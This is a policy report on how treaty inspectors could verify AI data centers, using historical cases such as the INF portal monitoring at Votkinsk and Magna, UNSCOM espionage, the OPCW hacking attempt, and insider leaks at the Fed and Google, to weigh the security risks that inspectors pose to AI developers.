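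### Why inspectors lived at the gates

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, but Article VI let each side keep making a missile with one stage that was "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned one. The Soviet Union needed this exception for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile it assembled at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, in the same plant that had assembled the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the Pentagon's history of the inspections, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20 left disguised as an SS-25.

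There was less reason to suspect the Magna plant, where Hercules had stopped making motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, in 1987. The United States was also not assembling a similar-looking missile. It opened the plant mainly because the treaty gave both sides equal inspection rights. Magna became the only American defense plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. An AI developer could likewise have to admit inspectors so that its government can offer something in return for access abroad.

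Inspectors at a plant gate could check only what passed through it. The CIA's deputy director conceded in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the treaty could not rule out hidden Soviet missiles without inspections anywhere and at any time, which Washington had given up.

### What the inspectors could and could not do

The Pershing plant stood inside a larger complex that still made other rocket motors. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk about his work as head of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, Roland Lajoie said the Americans had to fence off the Pershing area from the rest. The double fence was nine feet high and ran for two miles around 185 acres. Inside it, Hercules kept making rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week.

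The Soviet inspectors watched every vehicle leave and patrolled the fence at random times. They could inspect only cargo at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. Any vehicle carrying something that big had to use a single road past the inspectors, who checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. The two governments later lowered the minimum length to 3.25 meters. Smaller cargo left the plant unopened, so the size limit protected most of what Hercules shipped.

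There were about as many American escorts as Soviet inspectors. Lajoie told reporters that the escorts would "make sure they do what they have to, but no more", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Customs officers searched the inspectors' luggage, and American officials examined the prefabricated buildings that the Soviets flew in for their monitoring station. A data center would need to examine any equipment an inspector brought.

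At Votkinsk, the Americans lived on about 2.5 acres in front of the plant's main exit and patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. They worked in pairs. Cameras and ground sensors alerted them to departing vehicles, and an infrared device compared each vehicle's load with the dimensions of an SS-20. A nurse on the team, whose letter the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, recalled that inspectors had to ask 24 hours in advance to leave the compound. Their hosts often refused, and when they agreed, they always sent an escort.

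Confinement did not prevent close relationships. The Soviet Defense Ministry had hired young female language graduates to work with the mostly male American team, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports at least half a dozen marriages. The article presents them as a happy accident, and they are not evidence of spying, but they show how hard it is to keep inspectors and staff at a distance for years, even when the inspectors need permission to go for a walk. In Utah, the Americans let Soviet inspectors speak to service clubs and attend sports events, but not visit private homes.

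The Soviets rotated their team leaders at Magna about every two months, but only nine people filled the 18 postings between July 1988 and May 1991. The first leader, Anatoly Samarin, served four times. Rotation increases the number of outsiders who know a site, but an AI developer could limit that number by asking for a similar arrangement, with a small approved pool of inspectors who return after months away. Each inspector would, however, come to know the site and its staff quite well.

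### Contractors on the American team

Most of the Americans at Votkinsk were contractors. A subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft supplied up to 23 of the 30 under a $1.8 million contract. They included electronic technicians, civil engineers, linguists and cooks. A few officers and civilians from the inspection agency supervised them and dealt with the Soviets. A military task force had recommended using contractors partly because the new agency was supposed to keep its staff small.

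Using a contractor meant that the U.S. government did not have to post its own specialists to the Urals for 13 years, but it also put employees of a Hughes Aircraft subsidiary at the gate of a foreign weapons plant. Hughes worked on missiles and radar, so it might have found Soviet designs useful. The Soviets limited this risk by keeping the Americans outside the plant and controlling what the inspectors' instruments could measure. A private firm that inspected AI data centers could have a similar conflict of interest if it also worked for competing developers.

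### The CargoScan dispute

Washington considered one instrument, CargoScan, critical. It was an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar with a missile inside, and it measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters, so the machine had to detect a 20-centimeter difference through a canister and the wall of a railcar.

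Without the scanning machine, the inspectors could measure the canister from outside and choose eight missiles a year for the Soviets to uncover. Suppose, using invented figures, that the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and five were disguised SS-20s. Eight random checks would have a 42 percent chance of finding at least one. Scanning every missile should find all five, if the machine worked.

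But an X-ray of a legal missile could also expose secrets. Before the machine arrived, Lajoie said in his talk that it would let inspectors look through the railcar, the canister and even part of the missile. His inspectors were already "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty that did not cover intercontinental ballistic missiles. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about what design details the scans might show and how the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel. The Soviets' formal objections in February 1990 concerned the storage of magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and safety.

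On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The Americans asked to scan it, but the Soviets had not yet accepted that the scanner was ready. Both sides agreed to keep the car in a building on the American compound, under constant watch. On March 9, the Soviets announced that the car would leave, and they opened the canister at the Americans' request. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which suggested a legal SS-25, since the SS-20 had only two. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

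Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure under the agreed rules. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning missiles. According to Lifflander, Washington called the episode a treaty "ambiguity" instead of a violation.

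Opening the canister probably helped contain the dispute, because it let the Americans check the first missile another way while diplomats argued about the machine. AI inspectors would need a similar fallback. For example, a developer that objected to a sensor could switch off the affected chips until the two sides agreed. Without a fallback, inspectors would have to either accept an unexplained gap or accuse the developer of cheating.

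The delay is less encouraging. The Americans began watching the gate in July 1988 and then spent about 20 months without the instrument they considered essential. The treaty already included a right to such equipment, but the two governments still had to agree on buildings, technical documents, tests and procedures. A halt on AI training might also begin after the principles are agreed but before the equipment is ready, and a developer could complete many forbidden training runs in 20 months.

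### Soviet spies among the inspectors

American officials expected the Soviet Union to use the inspections for espionage. In 1988, one unnamed official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared* that ten inspectors on a short visit to a General Dynamics plant in San Diego would be some of the KGB's best officers, and that FBI agents would be "hanging from the rafters". James Geer, who led the FBI's intelligence division, told the newspaper that the Soviets could use visiting delegations to replace the intelligence officers they had lost when Washington expelled Soviet diplomats.

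The FBI believed that intelligence officers held about 35 percent of Soviet diplomatic posts. The same share of 30 resident inspectors would be ten or eleven people, but there is no public figure for how many of the inspectors at Magna were intelligence officers. According to *Work done* (Deseret News, 2001), Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah had predicted that the Soviets would send trained intelligence agents while the Americans sent hired technicians. Hatch worried about the defense companies within 31 miles of the inspectors' housing, which was as far as the inspectors could travel.

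Hatch's contrast was only partly right. The first two American commanders at Votkinsk had been military attachés in Moscow, and Lajoie had led a mission in East Germany whose intelligence officers observed Soviet forces. *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a Truthdig article by Scott Ritter, a member of the first American team, says Washington looked for Russia experts and found many who had held sensitive intelligence posts. They knew the language and the weapons. A rival government might want to send AI engineers to inspect a data center for similar reasons, and those engineers would also be the people most likely to recognize a valuable algorithm.

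The FBI was still worried three years later. In *Counterintelligence Challenges in a Changing World*, its director, William Sessions (1991), warned that arms treaties would give Soviet intelligence routine access to sensitive places and to "knowledgeable Americans". He gave no example of an inspector who had stolen anything, and many of the spies he discussed were Americans who already had access to secrets and offered to sell them. *Focus on Foreign Counterintelligence* (1991), in the same issue of the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin, describes an engineer at Hughes Aircraft who received $110,000 from a Polish agent for information that saved the Soviets about $185 million in research. Such an employee could have approached a Soviet inspector to sell secrets, even if the inspector never entered the plant.

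### How much the lack of known losses proves

When the last inspectors left Magna in May 2001, an American spokeswoman said that 13 years of cooperation had shown that such inspections could work. A spokesman for Alliant Techsystems, which by then ran the plant and was better placed than anyone to know whether it had lost trade secrets, declined to comment.

A theft could easily have stayed hidden. Sessions explained that officials relied on prosecutions to learn how much damage a spy had done. But the inspectors had some legal immunity, though less than diplomats, and to protect the treaty the government might have preferred to send a suspect home quietly. The FBI also keeps most of its counterintelligence work secret. Some thefts come to light only when an official on the other side reveals them, as a KGB officer did when he told French intelligence which Western technologies Moscow wanted.

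The absence of public reports of theft may be only weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the inspectors did or did not obtain an important secret. If the public would have learned of a theft 80 percent of the time, hearing of none should lower the estimated chance of a theft from 50 to about 17 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If the public would have learned of it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

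The inspectors' limited access is better evidence that the risk was low. They saw the outside of large rocket motors that had left the plant, but not the production lines or the staff's documents. Even an excellent spy would have had little to observe at work, and escorts controlled most contact with people who knew more. The record at Magna therefore supports keeping resident inspectors outside the building, but it is weak evidence that an AI developer could safely let them walk through the building every day.

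### How defense contractors learned to host inspectors

Other INF inspectors did go inside American plants, but only for short visits. General Dynamics had to admit teams of ten Soviets to its 1.6-million-square-foot complex in San Diego. The company learned of the first visit at 3:30 a.m. on July 3, 1988, four hours before it was due to begin. George Roos, an executive at the company, had already written a plan, taken Russian lessons and sent colleagues to a course on Soviet affairs.

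The rules amounted to an early form of managed access, in which a host admits inspectors but limits what they can see and do. Inspectors could look only at objects of a size the treaty covered. If they asked to see inside a box and the company refused, an American would take two photographs of it with a Soviet-owned camera, and both would go into the inspection report. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reports that production continued during two of the first three visits. The visits could last more than 32 hours.

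The photograph rule let the company protect an item without hiding its refusal from the inspectors' government. An AI developer that did not want inspectors to open a server could similarly let them photograph and seal it. The inspectors' governments could then decide whether to insist on opening it. The seal would stop anyone from secretly replacing parts during the dispute, but it would not show whether the server had been training a model.

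Hercules had also trained all its employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security precautions. The inspection agency found that some early security arrangements went too far. During rehearsals, Lajoie complained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* that there were "too many people in the security role, too close". The agency still intended to protect whatever the treaty did not cover, but wanted its escorts to be polite.

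In 1989, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act* cited an estimate that a treaty on long-range missiles might open about 2,500 Soviet locations to inspection, compared with 120 under the INF Treaty. American companies could expect more inspections too. The Pentagon set up the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program in 1990 to help defense sites prepare. Its members included the Energy and Commerce departments, the CIA and the FBI, according to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999).

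The program starts from the fact that fences and guards offer little protection against visitors with a treaty right to enter. Staff first need to know what the inspectors may demand and what the site may refuse. They then work out what secrets an inspector could see, hear or infer, and protect them, for example by covering equipment. Escorts have to know both sets of rights, because an escort who blocks a legitimate request can make an honest company look guilty. Chemical plants later used similar methods to receive weapons inspectors.

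Contractors can request teams of trained specialists, analyses of their vulnerabilities and help from counterintelligence staff under *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009), a Department of Defense instruction that updated the program. A similar service would suit AI developers, few of whom are likely to have hosted a foreign government's inspectors. The service could also examine developers' claims that certain equipment is too sensitive to show.

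### Gates, computations and memories

A banned missile had to leave the factory before an army could deploy it, and its stages were several meters long, so inspectors could learn a great deal by watching the exits. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a pocket-sized drive. A developer that has trained one in secret can also use it without moving it, so an inspector could search every truck leaving a data center and still miss the forbidden training inside.

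Chips are more like missile motors. An operator would need trucks to move thousands of them to a secret site, and inspectors at a gate could stop and check the loads. Inspectors could also watch for unexpected deliveries. These checks would help confirm the number of chips at a site, though someone could still carry a few out in a bag.

Cankaya's proposed taps on the network cables at the edge of a data center would record what passes through without showing inspectors the work inside, much as CargoScan was supposed to measure a missile without exposing its design. The Soviets needed only a tape measure at Magna, but the Americans needed an X-ray machine at Votkinsk because permitted and forbidden items looked alike. The Votkinsk case shows that even a narrow measurement can provoke a dispute under those conditions.

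A developer that keeps serving customers would be much like Votkinsk, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. One that shuts down a site completely would be closer to Magna. Inspectors there could live outside the fence, read a power meter and check vehicles for chips, and would rarely need to meet anyone who knew how the models worked.

This separation matters because escorts and luggage searches cannot erase what an inspector remembers. Hercules presumably had manufacturing methods that a visitor could have memorized, but the resident inspectors could not watch its employees use them. The Soviets who entered the San Diego plant had more chance to learn such things, but they left after a day or two. Resident inspectors inside an AI data center would have the San Diego visitors' access and the Magna team's time on site, a combination never tested under the INF Treaty.

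## Cases of inspectors who spied, leaked or were targeted

The best-documented case of a government using inspectors to spy is from Iraq in the 1990s, where American intelligence officers joined UN inspection teams and planted listening devices. In most other known cases, either spies targeted the inspectors or their agency, or an official tried to sell confidential information or used it in a new job. None of the cases involved an AI developer, and no inspector in them is known to have taken a company's technology to a rival state.

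Secrets can leak through inspections in four ways. An intelligence service can place its own officer on the team or recruit an existing inspector. It can also bug or hack inspectors without their knowledge. An inspector can also pass secrets to a private employer, with no foreign government involved.

### Spies on the inspection teams in Iraq

The UN created its Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence section, and in 1992 it asked governments for help. TIME reported in early 1999 that the United States had lent a spy plane and supplied satellite photographs, and that 40 or more other countries had contributed. Several sent intelligence experts to serve as inspectors, including a senior KGB officer from Russia.

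The eavesdropping began after 1995, when a defector who had overseen Iraq's weapons programs explained how Iraq hid those programs. The units that moved banned material also guarded Saddam Hussein, and UNSCOM wanted to listen to their radios. Scott Ritter, who had earlier served on the first American team at Votkinsk, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence, and inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. British analysts worked through thousands of hours of conversation, of which 99 percent was useless.

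By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders feared that Iraqi guards would search an inspector and find the interception equipment. The United States offered devices that needed no operator. In March 1998, officers of the US Defense Intelligence Agency entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and hid the devices in ordinary-looking objects. A satellite relayed the intercepted signals to the National Security Agency in Maryland.

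American officials told TIME that they had spied only to help the inspectors. They conceded that the recordings could also help track Saddam's guards and identify targets for bombing, though one said that the information "helped us only moderately". Because the same units hid weapons and protected Saddam, the inspectors could hardly listen for hidden weapons without also learning about his security. An instrument that searched an AI company's network for hidden training could raise the same problem if it also recorded how the company defended that network.

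Another American operation is harder to defend. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, recounts a March 1999 Washington Post report that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The intercepts had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about them. The evidence for this operation is somewhat weaker, because the newspaper relied on unnamed officials and the Clinton administration refused to comment on the antennas, though it had confirmed that it eavesdropped on Iraq's security services.

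If the report is right, the technicians did not need any inspector's help. A developer that accepted cameras or sensors to keep people out of its data center would face a similar risk from whoever supplied and repaired the equipment.

Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. It barred the commission's American employees from the country and stopped cooperating in October 1998, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*. UNSCOM withdrew before American and British airstrikes that December and never returned. Details of the spying became public only in the following months, so the publicity did not end the inspections, but it made them harder to revive. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and both of UNSCOM's leaders worried that it would also hamper the verification of future arms agreements.

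A UN panel recommended in March 1999 that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, which at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. In *Disarming Iraq*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Phillips (2002) complained that the new inspectors would also lack experience and direct access to intelligence from governments. UNSCOM had relied on such intelligence to find weapons that Iraq had not declared, and despite Iraq's obstruction it destroyed more banned weapons than the American-led coalition had during the Gulf War.

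UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM had left. An AI agreement could hardly survive so long a gap.

### Officials who worked for a foreign service, or tried to

The closest American examples of recruitment after appointment involve staff of supervisory agencies who were not inspectors. John Rogers was a senior adviser at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and had access to confidential material about interest rates. Prosecutors charged him in January 2025 with conspiring to steal the bank's trade secrets for China.

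The US Department of Justice's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison* gives the prosecutors' account. Rogers met a Chinese intelligence operative at a conference in China in 2017. Over the following years, he visited the operative and his associates in hotel rooms, supposedly to teach classes, and passed on information the operative had asked him to collect. He printed restricted documents for one trip and removed the classification markings from others before emailing them to himself. In return, he received university professorships, money and help with his new wife. China could have used early knowledge of interest-rate decisions to trade its roughly $1.5 trillion in US government bonds.

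Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the jury acquitted Rogers of conspiring to steal restricted information for China but convicted him of making a false statement. In 2020, investigators had asked him whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Federal Reserve, and he had answered "Never." The conviction implies that he had shared such information with an outsider. In July 2026, a judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison.

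The alleged recruitment would be hard to distinguish from ordinary academic life. An inspector who knew enough about AI to be useful would receive conference invitations and teaching offers, most of them harmless.

In 2010, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which posts resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, dismissed Charles Eccleston from an office job. In 2013, he walked into a foreign embassy in Manila and offered to sell a list of more than 5,000 email accounts that he said belonged to the commission's staff. He said he would try China, Iran or Venezuela if the embassy was not interested. The embassy's government told the FBI, whose undercover agents then posed as that government's representatives.

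An agent paid Eccleston $5,000 for about 1,200 email addresses, which turned out to be publicly available. Eccleston then offered to help infect government computers, and in January 2015 he emailed about 80 Energy Department employees a link that he believed would install a virus. The FBI had supplied the link, which was harmless. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and received 18 months in prison.

Nobody is known to have lost secrets to Eccleston, but when he approached the embassy, almost three years after leaving the commission, he still expected his knowledge of its staff to be worth money. A former inspector would likewise know the names and duties of the people who guard a data center, which would help an attacker write convincing emails to them.

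### Watching and hacking the inspectors

Iraq spied on UNSCOM while American intelligence was using the commission to collect information on Iraq. Phillips reports that Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and monitored their radios. They also sought information at UNSCOM's field office in Bahrain and at UN headquarters in New York. When the 1995 defector met UNSCOM's chairman in Jordan, he recognized the interpreter as an Iraqi agent he had placed in the commission himself.

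Iraq wanted advance warning of inspections, and a panel of former inspectors estimated that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections (roughly 2 percent) had truly surprised the Iraqis. This estimate is an impression, not a count of leaks, and Iraqi officials could have guessed some destinations from a convoy's direction. Phillips was also arguing for a much tougher policy toward Iraq, and parts of his case, such as the claim that Iraq still had large biological weapons stocks, proved wrong after the 2003 invasion. But several kinds of evidence support the claim that Iraq spied on the inspectors, and the Council on Foreign Relations also mentions it.

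An AI developer that wanted to cheat would have a similar motive. Cankaya's sampling scheme, for example, would fail if the developer learned in advance which records the inspectors would check. Inspectors therefore need to protect their own plans as well as the developer's secrets, since either could leak from a hotel room.

Foreign intelligence services have also targeted an inspectorate's headquarters. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, traveled to The Hague on diplomatic passports and parked a rented car beside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An antenna in the trunk pointed at the building. Dutch military intelligence concluded that the men were trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network. At the time, the OPCW was working on the nerve-agent poisoning in England of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and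 on a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

The Dutch stopped the operation before the men got into the network. They seized the equipment and put the men on a plane to Moscow the same day. The Netherlands made the case public in October 2018, when the United States also charged seven GRU officers over a wider hacking campaign. Russia denied wrongdoing, and none of the seven has stood trial. The OPCW continued its investigations.

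The evidence in this case is unusually strong, because the Dutch caught the men with the equipment and published photographs of it. They also found train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyzes samples for the OPCW, and signs of earlier operations. According to the American indictment, two of the men had earlier traveled to Lausanne, broken into a hotel's wireless network and gained access to a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop.

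The OPCW was targeted even though its inspectors did nothing wrong, and the same could happen to an inspectorate that holds an AI developer's records. A data center built to resist the most capable states might be very hard to enter. But if its operator sent network diagrams or usage records to an inspectorate in an ordinary office building, a thief could try to steal them there or from an inspector's laptop in a hotel.

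### Taking secrets to the next job

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before he joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in July 2014. At Goldman, he helped advise a smaller bank that he had previously supervised. He brought confidential documents about that bank with him and obtained more from Jason Gross, a former colleague who still worked at the New York Fed. The documents included information that regulators had gathered during examinations.

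Other Goldman employees noticed in September 2014 that Bansal was circulating what looked like confidential regulatory material. The company dismissed him and his supervisor and told the authorities. Bansal and Gross later pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. It also agreed not to do certain consulting work for three years. Bank examinations continued as before.

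The Federal Reserve found that the misuse went beyond Bansal, and that Goldman staff had used confidential supervisory information in presentations to win clients. This makes the case more worrying for AI developers than a theft by one man. A new employee wanted to be useful, a friend helped him, and the company profited from the regulator's confidential information, all without a planned espionage operation. An inspector who moved from a data center to a competing AI developer might do the same.

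Colleagues could catch Bansal because he passed around documents. They would have had more trouble catching him if he had remembered the contents and used them only to give advice.

Former inspectors can also use what they know to defeat inspections. According to Phillips, the Iraqi official in charge of nuclear safeguards boasted after the Gulf War that he had been able to deceive IAEA inspectors because he used to be one. An AI developer that wanted to cheat could likewise hire a former inspector, perhaps without breaking any law, to learn the inspectorate's secrets, such as which checks inspectors skip when short of time.

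### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has accused the IAEA of almost every kind of leak described above. The IAEA checks that Iran does not divert uranium to weapons. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked several of the sites it monitored. Iranian officials then claimed that the agency's information had helped the attackers, but they have published no evidence that an inspector supplied it.

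On June 28, the deputy speaker of parliament, Hamid Reza Haji Babaei, announced that Iran would no longer admit the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, or allow cameras at its nuclear sites. He said Iran had found sensitive data about its facilities in documents obtained from Israel, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iran bars Grossi, IAEA cameras from nuclear sites* (2025). If those documents are genuine, they show that Israel had the data, but not how Israel got it. Israel could have used satellites, hacked Iranian computers or recruited Iranians.

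Another lawmaker, Mahmoud Nabavian, made a more specific charge in July. Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) quotes him as saying that guards found chips in inspectors' shoes every time they searched them. In the reported remarks, he did not name any inspector, say what the chips did, or explain why Iran had kept admitting inspectors who wore them. Nabavian also asked how the outside world could have learned about the enrichment plant at Natanz. An Iranian opposition group had revealed it publicly in 2002, before IAEA inspectors first visited.

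Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said later in 2025 that the first site struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location. But Iranians built and ran the plant, so the agency cannot have been the only possible source. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* also reports his complaint that inspectors had planned to visit one of the sites on the morning of the attack, which suggests that the inspectors did not expect the attack.

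Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, claimed instead that Israel had spied on the IAEA. As proof, he said he had Israeli files containing personal photographs of Grossi and his family, according to Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. Israel would have had less need to spy on Grossi if he was working for it, as some lawmakers claimed. But Eslami was still accusing Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies in November 2026, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

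In May 2025, the IAEA made its own accusation, telling member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed its highly confidential documents. According to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, Grossi said this had happened a few years earlier and that the agency's files included documents from member states and its own assessments. Iran called the charge slander without "any substantiated proof or document" in a reply the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA is well placed to recognize its own documents, so its claim deserves more weight than the story about the shoes. But it has not published its evidence either, or explained how Iran got the documents.

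Other governments learn some of Iran's information without spying, because the IAEA reports its findings to its members. These reports are confidential, but journalists at Reuters and the Associated Press have read them within days, sometimes on the day the agency sent them out. The draft AI treaty would also share reports on training runs between governments, so a developer would have to assume that anything in them could become public.

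The spying charges were only one reason the inspections have suffered badly. Iran suspended cooperation by law and expelled inspectors on July 4, 2025. According to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, the agency's failure to condemn the strikes was the final grievance that led to the suspension. An agreement reached in Cairo that September was meant to restore some access, but the United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran was still rejecting inspection demands at the end of the month.

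Iran could shut the inspectors out without proving its accusations, and the IAEA has no practical way to prove that none of its staff ever passed on a secret. An AI inspectorate would be equally vulnerable to a host government that wanted an excuse to expel it.

### Linwei Ding and the risk from employees

AI companies already face the risk of theft by their own staff. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying its files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to hire him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the information into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The indictment also describes another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make him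 appear to be at work while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026, but on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, which require that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the seven counts of trade secret theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that there was no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

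Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Rogers received a prison sentence more than three times as long for lying. Ding has appealed, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

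The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should worry developers more than a skillful theft would, because a trained intelligence officer with the same access could have done better. But Ding had that access because he was an engineer, and an inspector who counted chips and read meters would have had no account from which to copy the files.

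Nevo's calculation covered only the people who can read a model's weights, but many more people know something about training methods, customers or the building. The following example and table use invented numbers to show how much a few inspectors would add to the risk that these employees and contractors already pose. Suppose a developer has 3,000 such people, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking something important in a given year. The developer should then expect three leaks a year. The table adds four inspectors with the same access.

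| Chance that each inspector leaks in a year | Expected leaks from four inspectors | Increase over the three leaks from staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, the same as an employee | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| 1%, ten times an employee's | 0.04 | 1.3% |
| 50%, plausible if a rival state's intelligence service picks them | 2 | 67% |

The inspectors' employer therefore matters far more than their number. Four inspectors hired by a neutral body, if they are about as trustworthy as the staff, hardly change the total risk, but four officers sent by a rival state could add two-thirds as much risk as the entire workforce already poses.

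Inspectors' limited access would lower the last row's 67 percent. If a typical leak by an inspector who sees only racks and meters did a twentieth of the damage of a typical employee leak, the figure would fall to about 3 percent. This adjustment works well for algorithmic secrets, which an inspector would rarely encounter in a data hall. It works less well for the site's defenses, because perhaps only a few dozen guards and technicians know them as thoroughly as a resident inspector would, so inspectors would make up a much larger share of the people who could leak them.

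The table also treats each leak as a separate event. Officers of the same service would follow the same orders, so either all four would spy or none would. They would also report to the same government, which would gain little from a fourth copy of a secret. If that government had already recruited an employee, it might learn nothing new even from the first copy.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

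We can't calculate real percentages from the known cases to replace the invented ones, because the cases came to light in very different ways, often by luck and sometimes years later.

| Case | Began | Became public | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment | 1996 | 1999 | American officials who spoke to a newspaper |
| Attempt to hack the OPCW | April 2018 | October 2018 | Dutch military intelligence |
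| New York Fed documents at Goldman Sachs | 2014 | 2014 | Goldman Sachs |
| Rogers's alleged work for China | 2017 | 2025 | Federal Reserve investigators and the FBI |
| Eccleston's offer to sell email addresses | 2013 | 2015 | The embassy he approached |

The exposed cases don't show how many others remain secret, and there may be none or many. An embassy could have bought Eccleston's list and kept quiet. The antennas might still be secret if the officials who described them had kept quiet too.

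The known cases are hard to count. Rogers counts if the standard is sharing restricted information, but not if it is a conviction for espionage. Eccleston worked for a regulator but never inspected a plant. Iran's accusations would add several cases if they were true.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of years inspectors spent with comparable access, and nobody publishes one. The IAEA's Iran office offers a partial example. In its 2025 reply, Iran put the office's staff at 125 inspectors at the end of 2024, a year in which the agency carried out 493 inspections in the country. If these inspectors each worked for one year, none was caught passing secrets, and every leak would have come to light, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the yearly risk per inspector would be about 2.4 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/125)).

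If only one leak in ten were discovered, the limit would rise to about 24 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of four inspectors leaks in a year would be 67 percent, compared with 9 percent at the original limit. The clean record is consistent with both limits, and nobody knows what share of leaks is discovered.

The circumstances also differ too much to combine the cases. UNSCOM inspected Iraq, a defeated enemy that the United States was still bombing, and UNSCOM's members had asked intelligence services for help. Under an AI agreement between two powers, each would have inspectors in the other's data centers and could retaliate by expelling the other's inspectors. The threat of expulsion might discourage spying, but the secrets would also be worth more.

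Public cases probably also overrepresent clumsy offenders. Eccleston tried to sell public information to an embassy that reported him, and Ding copied files to an account that Google could trace to him. A careful inspector who memorized a training method and described it at home a year later would leave no file to find.

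## Clearances, compartments and other controls on inspectors

A government can investigate its own citizens' debts, relatives and foreign contacts before giving them access to secrets. Even this vetting takes months and has missed spies who kept working for years. A government can learn much less about an inspector sent by an international body or a rival state. Vetting is therefore weakest for the inspectors developers have most reason to fear, and a developer would mainly have to limit what those inspectors can see, touch and carry away.

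### How a security clearance works

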